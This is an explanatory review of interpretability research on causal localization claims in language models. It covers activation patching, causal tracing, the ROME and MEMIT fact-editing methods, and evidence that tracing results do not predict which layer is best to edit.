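# Outside challenges to causal localization claims in interpretability: fact editing and subspace patching

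## What does it mean to say that a model stores or computes something in one place?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal computation. Much of their work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, concludes that something is in a particular place, such as that one layer holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or that a certain combination of internal values represents which of two names came first in a sentence. To support such a conclusion, a researcher usually intervenes by changing the model's internal values at that place and checking whether the output changes accordingly. A *causal localization claim* is a claim, supported by an intervention, that a given part of a model stores or computes a given thing.

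Other researchers challenged two such claims in 2023. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a leading method for locating facts inside a model gives almost no guidance about which layer to edit to change a fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that an intervention that alters only a small part of an activation can change a model's behavior through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. The intervention's developers reject this criticism. Following both disputes requires knowing a few parts of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a little linear algebra.

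### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in which Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments, has 28 layers; GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next.

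The vector at each token position changes by addition as it passes through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. If h is the vector when a layer begins and h′ the vector when it ends, then

h′ = h + a + m,

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m the contribution of its MLP. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and several layers can add to the same quantity. This already makes "where" an awkward question, since the value that finally matters may have many contributors.

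*Attention heads* move information between token positions. Each head takes information from the stream at the current position and earlier ones, and adds its result to the stream at the current position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model's prediction comes from the last token, "in", so any information computed about the landmark at "Tower" has to pass through attention heads to affect it.

The *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. An *up-projection*, the matrix W_in, expands the stream vector into a longer list of *hidden units*, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each hidden unit separately. Finally the *down-projection*, the matrix W_out, turns the hidden units back into a vector of the stream's size. Leaving out a rescaling step, the contribution to the stream is

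m = W_out σ(W_in x),

where x is the stream vector that enters the MLP layer. The down-projection is the only route by which the hidden units can affect the rest of the model.

W_in and W_out consist of *weights*, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The stream vectors and hidden units are *activations*, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Strictly speaking, only weights can store a fact, since activations do not survive from one prompt to the next. However, much of the evidence about where facts are stored comes from experiments on activations, and drawing conclusions about weights from it requires a further argument.

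### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, which some papers call an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a model on one input while overwriting some of its activations with those from another run. Makelov and colleagues explain it with two landmarks. With an unpatched run added for comparison, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". Save the activation at one place, for instance the output of a middle MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name.
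2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" without interfering. It answers "Rome". Record the scores it gives to "Rome" and to "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but at the chosen place overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the remaining computation proceed normally.
4. Compare the scores with those from the unpatched run. A shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" indicates that the place carries something that tells the two landmarks apart, and that later parts of the model respond to it.

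The researcher then repeats this for other layers, positions and components. A patched run usually gives scores between those of the two ordinary runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the choice of prompts largely determines what a patching experiment locates. Both prompts here are in English, name a landmark and need a location to complete them, so patching between them tests only the remaining difference. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. If both prompts named the Colosseum but one needed its city and the other its country, the experiment would locate what decides which attribute the model recalls. Setting an activation to zero gives no such control, because it removes everything the activation carried.

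A successful patch can be weaker evidence about location than it seems. The model computes its prediction only from the stream at the last token after the last layer, so a patch there has to produce "Paris", whatever happened earlier. This is also true, in a weaker form, at earlier layers. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, patching the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that by layer 20 the stream at "Tower" carries enough information to determine the answer, but not which of the preceding layers put it there.

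The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a place *suffices* to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the behaviour *needs* the place. If a component C works only when A and B both work, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact.

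### Why intervene at all?

Researchers can also study a model without intervening on it. In a *probing* experiment, they train a separate classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model's own predictions depend on it. Belinkov (2021) treats this as a main limitation of the approach in *Probing Classifiers*. He reviews a study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. They found that removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily cause a large drop in the model's performance. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example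 of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

Patching avoids this difficulty because the researcher sets the value. In the experiment with landmarks, the prompt, the weights and every activation before the patch are the same as in the ordinary Colosseum run, so any change in the output must come from the overwritten activation. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) brought this reasoning to language models by borrowing mediation analysis, a method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly and also through the aspirin that the patient takes alongside it. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

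### Directions, projections and the two spaces of a matrix

A "place" can also be smaller than a layer or a head. Many researchers think that models represent concepts along *directions* in the space of activations. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and it may mix hundreds of hidden units. The *projection* of an activation on v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Subspace patching, the method in the second dispute, swaps only these projections between two runs and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

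Whether a direction can affect the output depends on the next matrix. The *null space* of a matrix contains the directions it sends to zero. Its *row space* contains the directions at right angles to those, and only a vector's component in the row space affects the matrix's output.

Suppose a toy MLP layer has two hidden units and a one-dimensional stream, so that W_out is a single row, (3, 4). If the hidden units have the values (10, 5), the output is 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 50. The row space of W_out is the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1. The null space is the direction n = (0.8, −0.6), since 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The projection of (10, 5) is 6 + 4 = 10 on r and 8 − 3 = 5 on n.

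Raising the projection on n from 5 to 10 sets the hidden units to (14, 2). Both units change considerably, but the output is still 3 × 14 + 4 × 2 = 50. Raising the projection on r by 5 instead sets the hidden units to (13, 9), and the output becomes 75.

Most directions lie in neither space. For example, the direction of the first hidden unit, (1, 0), is a mixture of the two, 0.6r + 0.8n. In real models the null space is large. If an MLP layer has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, the null space of the down-projection has at least three quarters as many dimensions as the hidden space.

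The toy layer also shows how a probe can mislead. Suppose the projection on n is always 5 for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and always −5 for prompts about the Colosseum. A probe on the hidden units could then identify the landmark perfectly, but no change to that projection would alter what the layer adds to the stream.

### Presence, use and the best place to intervene

"The model stores this fact in layer 15" can mean that information about the fact is *present* there, or that the model *uses* that information when it answers. A reader may also take it as advice that layer 15 is the *best place to intervene* to change the answer. None of these claims implies another, so each needs its own evidence.

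Probing tests whether information is present in a model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. They complain that researchers sometimes assume they can turn a concept up or down because they can decode it.

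Evidence of use comes from interventions such as patching. According to Joshi and colleagues, such evidence supports only the conclusion that intervening at the place changes refusal under the conditions tested. Calling the place *the* refusal mechanism would be a further claim. A patch that has no effect is also inconclusive. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally contribute little but take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and cite a study in which these heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

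An effect measured at one place in a model may also change when another part of the model changes. Suppose that patching one head shifts the model's preference between two answers by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. They tested this on two linked heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The usual assumption that effects carry over held up well for that pair, though they treat the result as exploratory.

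To find the best place to intervene, a researcher has to attempt the same change at many places and rank the results. Hase and colleagues note that many earlier studies had checked a localization by editing the suggested component and seeing the behaviour change. This check does not show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, or that an edit elsewhere would have done worse. The additive stream gives some reason to expect that the best place to edit will differ from the place where the information is stored. An edit at one layer may outweigh what other layers have contributed, and so change the answer without touching the place the original information came from.

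On this reading, Hase and colleagues dispute the inference that one should edit a model where it carries the information. Makelov and colleagues dispute the seemingly safer inference that if an intervention succeeds, the model itself uses what the researcher changed.

### Who claimed what, 2022 to 2024

- **February 2022.** Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, argued that MLP layers in the middle of GPT models recall facts while processing the last token of the subject's name. Their evidence was causal tracing, a form of patching, together with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one down-projection. They took the success of the edits as confirmation of where the facts are.
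- **January 2023.** Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact and found the two essentially unrelated.
- **March 2023.** Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent which subspace to patch, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They reported perfect matches between learned subspaces and simple concepts in two experiments.
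- **May 2023.** Wu and colleagues extended DAS to Alpaca, a much larger language model, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Their version also learns how large the subspace should be, which previously took a manual search.
- **November 2023.** Makelov and colleagues argued that subspace patching, including patching with DAS, can produce an "interpretability illusion". They also offered their mechanism as an explanation of what Hase and colleagues had found.
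- **January 2024.** Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label and described the phenomenon as a plain fact about how networks represent things.

The challengers were outsiders only in the sense that they had not developed the methods they tested. Hase and colleagues worked at Google Research and the University of North Carolina, while the ROME team was based at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion. Hase and colleagues used a public model and the ROME team's released dataset, and they thank Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions with them. Makelov and Lange worked at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. Their co-author Nanda had helped write the 2021 framework from which the term "residual stream" comes. The three used DAS to find the directions whose meaning they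 questioned, and Geiger, one of the method's inventors, gave them feedback.

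## What did the authors of ROME claim about where facts are stored?

Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They traced activations to find the parts of the model that matter for recall, then used ROME to change the weights in one of them.

### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Space Needle, the relation "is in the city of", and Seattle. A prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Causal tracing is activation patching between this prompt and a noisy copy of it, in three runs:

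1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The model then usually misses the answer.
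3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run.

If P is the probability of the correct object in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted),

tracing effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5. The total effect is 0.8 and the tracing effect is 0.4. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the places from which the model can recover the answer.

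Restoring the residual stream at a single layer can be enough to recover the correct answer. One MLP layer's output is only one contribution to that stream, and Meng and colleagues found that restoring it alone generally had a negligible effect. They therefore restored ten adjacent layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. They did the same for attention. Each point on the MLP map, the main evidence for the storage claim, therefore shows the joint effect of restoring ten layers.

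### What the traces showed

The main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. The averages over all the facts peaked as follows, numbering layers from 0:

| Restored activation | Token | Layer of the peak | Tracing effect (points) |
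|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | last of the subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last of the prompt | centred on 32 | about 8 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its appendix has the restored probability rising to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points.)

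A strong effect at the last token of the prompt is unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there. Meng and colleagues presented the earlier site, at the end of the subject's name, as the discovery. MLP layers contribute a lot at that site, and attention contributes little.

A second experiment tested whether the MLP layers at the last subject token are necessary. The researchers restored the stream at that token as before, but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. This would be expected if the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject into information about it, since a vector restored below those layers still has to be processed by them, while one restored above them already contains the result. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference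 between low and higher layers.

Individual facts varied more than the averages show. When the researchers chose the best window of MLP layers separately for each fact, the average recovered probability was 23.6%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. Some of that gap comes from selection, because the maximum of several noisy measurements is biased upward. But some facts clearly depart from the pattern. For the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first in the name, and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

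From this evidence, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties of it. The outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, rather than each fact having its own layer, so they thought it reasonable to test the hypothesis by editing just one layer.

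### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME treats the down-projection matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory of *keys* and *values*. A key k is the vector of hidden-unit activations the layer computes at a subject's last token. The value v = Wk is the vector the layer then adds to the residual stream. The key identifies the subject, and the value encodes the information the layer retrieves about it.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* for the Space Needle. It runs the model on the name preceded by various short random texts, then averages the hidden units at the last token to make the key less dependent on context. Without the random texts, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

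ROME uses gradient descent to find the new value v\*, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP output at the last subject token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the subject's location without changing what kind of thing the model treats it as. This search does not change any weights.

The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME takes the one that least disturbs the pairs already in the layer. If the columns of K are the existing keys and those of V their values, the problem is to

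minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, which implies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the condition for the minimum becomes

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Hence

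Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Substituting this into Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator is the difference between the target output for the key and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number. ROME adds a column times a row to W, and this product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody can list the keys a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 hidden vectors that GPT-2 XL computed on Wikipedia text.

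The matrix C determines which weights change most. Take the toy layer with two hidden units and W = (3, 4), and suppose the key is (1, 1). The output is 7, and we want 12. Adding 2.5 to each weight would give 12. But suppose the second unit is more active on other text, so that C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0.25), Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4, and ROME adds (4, 1). The new matrix, (7, 5), also gives 12 for the key, but the first weight changes more because other keys use it less.

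The formula makes Ŵk\* = v\* true at any layer, whether or not the fact was stored there before. It doesn't require a transformer either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, on the grounds that any linear transformation can serve as a key-value memory. Evidence about storage would therefore have to come from how the edited model behaves, and it is disputed whether even a successful edit shows where the fact was stored.

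Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. They said they chose it because, in their tracing results, it is at the centre of the MLP effect and roughly where the freezing experiment showed the transition.

### Testing the edits, and the link to tracing

An edit that changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower might work for only one wording of the prompt, or it might change the model's answer about the Louvre too. To detect such failures, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false fact to which the model initially gives a low probability, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. It also contains two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about similar subjects, whose answers the edit should not change.

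The following percentages are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
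| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. However, it edits facts in only one direction, which matters for what counts as "a fact". After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the reverse statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", needs a separate edit.

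To connect editing with tracing, Meng and colleagues repeated the ROME edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and averaged the results. Edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, edits in the middle layers generalized best and changed similar subjects least. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the MLP traces. The researchers reported "strong correlations with the causal analysis" and concluded that they probably had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

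This agreement is real evidence, since the edits could have worked best at other layers. But it compares two curves that each average over many facts, and these can peak at the same layer even if the trace for a given fact doesn't predict where an edit to that fact will work. Hase and colleagues later tested whether it does. The agreement is also specific to ROME. When Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer of GPT-2 XL to fine-tune, they chose layer 1, or layer 0 when they limited weight changes, both far from the traced peak.

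### MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. When it was applied repeatedly to GPT-J, it performed well up to 10 edits, but its performance was deteriorating by 32. Most of the same team later introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts together, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022).

MEMIT relies on tracing for a range of layers instead of a single one. In GPT-J, freezing the MLP outputs made a large difference to the tracing effect up to about layer 8, and the team chose layers 3 to 8. The method then works in two stages:

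1. For each new fact, gradient descent finds a stream vector z that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the vector h at the last subject token after layer 8.
2. Starting from layer 3, MEMIT changes each down-projection so that it supplies part of the difference z − h. Layer 3 aims for a sixth of it, layer 4 for a fifth of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 aims for all of the rest. After each change MEMIT runs the model again, because an edit in one layer alters the inputs of the next.

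With many new facts, an exact constraint for each one is no longer practical. MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new pairs together, which gives the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the differences between the wanted and current outputs for those keys. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME and includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect the old pairs.

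After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases. The true answer remained more probable for 73.7% of the prompts about similar subjects. ROME scored about 50% on each measure, but it generalized better to paraphrases when there were few edits.

MEMIT fits the original hypothesis that several MLP layers jointly build up what the model recalls. It also makes it harder to say where a fact is stored, because each edit writes the new fact into six matrices by design. Its main experiments edited only the range of layers chosen using causal tracing, so they don't show whether editing another range would have worked less well.

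### How much does the map depend on the method?

Meng and colleagues checked whether their choice of noise mattered. The overall pattern remained when they drew the noise from other distributions and when they corrupted an extra token after the subject. When they reduced the noise's standard deviation from three times that of the token vectors to the same value, the total effect became too small to trace. None of these variants replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise.

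Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, with replacing it with the subject of another prompt. They used 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as one asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower and one for the city of Kinkakuji Temple. After each change, they restored five adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

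They suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms because such inputs did not appear in its training. Their evidence comes from a different task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name that was mentioned only once. Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When noise is added to the repeated name, they attend almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that control where these heads attend recovered the behaviour fully when the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise.

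The difference may also have a simpler cause. Swapping one landmark for another leaves in place everything the two have in common, so restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes them. Noise removes much more, so there is more to restore. If so, the two maps measure somewhat different things, and the low peak with swapped subjects does not show that the high one was an artefact. Zhang and Nanda do not go as far as calling the results with noise illusory. They found a sharper peak with swapped numbers than with noise on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

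The number of layers restored together also affects the result. With the original noise and probability measure, restoring MLP layers one at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, a peak "at layer 17" in a map made with a ten-layer window shows the effect of restoring all ten layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

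Even the emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on how one measures the effect. Zhang and Nanda used both probability and the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. With noise and a window of five, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. The last token had the larger total effect in three of these four comparisons, but by very different margins.

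Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also object to noise, but their alternative made the map of GPT-2 XL sharper. They object because noise can insert misleading information as well as delete information about the subject. They instead replaced the subject's token vectors with a constant trained to do as little extra damage as possible. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Some single attention layers now had visible effects. However, they trained the constant to make restoration succeed at the place under test, so each measurement favours the place being tested.

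The original paper found much the same early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as in GPT-2 XL, though with more attention activity in the first layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models. Most GPT and LLaMA models fitted the account of early and middle MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

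Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen models store facts largely in early attention, but the results of their freezing test suggest otherwise. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layer where the tracing effect was most concentrated reduced that effect by only 8.25%, while freezing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 83.55%. They attribute this to information bypassing the frozen attention layer, and they put more trust in a third test, in which zeroing the output of early attention layers impaired recall. All three results also fit another explanation, in which early attention gathers the tokens of the subject's name into one vector, as the MEMIT paper proposes for GPT models, and the MLP layers then use that vector to recall the fact. Restoring or removing the gathered name would strongly affect the answer even if the fact itself were stored in the MLP weights.

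Researchers still use tracing with noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) extends it to models in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, or "experts", and varies the strength of the noise as a check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the original noise level and ten-layer windows to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It reports that factual recall in these models is spread over more layers and positions, and that lower confidence in the answers does not explain the difference. As in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP output of a single layer was not enough to recover the answer.

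## Does causal tracing predict which layer is best to edit?

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship in GPT-J between the layer where a fact's trace peaks and the layer where that fact is easiest to rewrite. Meng and colleagues had taken the agreement between averaged edits and averaged traces as confirmation that they had found where the facts are. If they had, the agreement should also hold for individual facts, so that a fact whose trace peaks at layer 20 is easier to rewrite at layer 20 than at layer 6.

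Hase and his colleagues had not planned to check the ROME team's interpretation. In AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a podcast interview, Hase recalls that the tracing results replicated without trouble, but about 20% of the facts seemed to be in later MLP layers. Editing those facts in later layers, and the rest in early layers as ROME already did, looked like an easy improvement. It didn't work, because early layers were better for editing regardless of what the trace showed.

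### One edit and one trace at each layer

Hase and colleagues started with about a tenth of CounterFact, the ROME team's dataset, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. A completion counted as correct if the true answer appeared within the first 36 tokens, which happened for 32.6% of the records. Without this filter, they would have been trying to locate facts that the model hadn't learned.

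They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They number the layers from 1, so layer 28 is the last. In one record, the edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. Their main measure of success is the *rewrite score*, the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, then

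rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p).

An edit that raises "Sweden" from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so it scores 0.5.

They turned the tracing effect into a fraction as well:

fractional tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted)).

A value of 0 means restoring the activations made no difference, and 1 means it brought back all the probability the noise had removed. In the earlier Space Needle example, the tracing effect is 0.4 and the total effect is 0.8, so the fraction is 0.5.

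Tracing produces a value for every combination of token and layer. Hase and colleagues took the largest effect across tokens at each layer, so that for each fact and edited layer they could compare one tracing effect with one rewrite score. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time, whereas the ROME paper restored ten.

Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT successfully edit GPT-J. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. The exact peak depends partly on the size of the window. A ten-layer window at layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, but at layer 1 it restores only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it. Wide windows therefore favour layer 5 over the layers before it. Narrowing the window moved many of the early peaks towards layer 1, and moved late peaks from layer 24 towards layer 28.

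### The correlation is close to zero

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite at that layer. With 652 facts, the correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation was near zero at most other layers.

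Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used linear regression to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variance in the scores that a regression accounts for:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer alone | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect alone | 0.016 |
| Layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

The first regression predicts that every edit will get the average score for its layer, whatever the fact. The third also uses the tracing effect, with a separate slope for each layer, so it could detect a relationship that exists only at some layers. Adding the tracing effect explained just 0.1 percentage points more of the variance. They concluded that anyone editing a fact should choose an early or middle layer and ignore the trace.

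### Making the edit more like the trace

Perhaps tracing and ROME are simply too different to compare. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and brings back the true answer, while ROME starts from a normal prompt and puts in a false one. Hase and colleagues call ROME's task Error Injection, and they designed four other editing problems that resemble tracing more closely in some respect. For the university in Madrid, these are:

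- **Tracing Reversal.** The prompt is normal. The edit raises the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy.
- **Fact Erasure.** The prompt is normal, and the edit lowers the probability of "Spain". For this problem they used the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase.
- **Fact Amplification.** The prompt is normal, and the edit raises the probability of "Spain" further. Even when GPT-J answers correctly, this probability is often well below 1.
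- **Fact Forcing.** The subject has noise added to it, as in tracing, and the edit raises the probability of "Spain" despite the noise.

Fact Forcing is the kind of edit most similar to causal tracing because it has the same input and the same goal. It has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about corrupted names, but if where a fact is stored matters for any kind of edit, it should matter for this one.

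They tried each problem with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which here spread each change over five layers), constrained finetuning of one layer, and constrained finetuning of five adjacent layers. Constrained finetuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent but limits how far each weight can move. A method that edits five layers can edit exactly the five that tracing restores.

The table gives the percentage of variance in rewrite score that the layer alone explains and, in brackets, the percentage points that tracing adds.

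| Problem | Finetuning, one layer | Finetuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
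| Fact Forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

The largest gain from tracing was 3.2 points, for Fact Forcing with finetuning of five layers. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for Fact Erasure, which may be the most surprising result, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it. Matching the number of edited layers to the tracing window made little difference for any of the problems.

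Hase and colleagues attribute the better result for Fact Forcing to the noisy input. They rule out the choice of answer and the direction of the change, because results were similar whether the edit promoted a false answer, the noisy answer or the true one, and whether it erased or amplified a fact. But the noise can't be the whole explanation. With the same noisy inputs, tracing added only 0.3 points for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT, less than the 1.5 points it added for ROME in Tracing Reversal, where the input is clean. A clear relationship appeared only when finetuning was used with noisy inputs, and the paper doesn't explain why the editing method matters so much.

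### Checks with other settings

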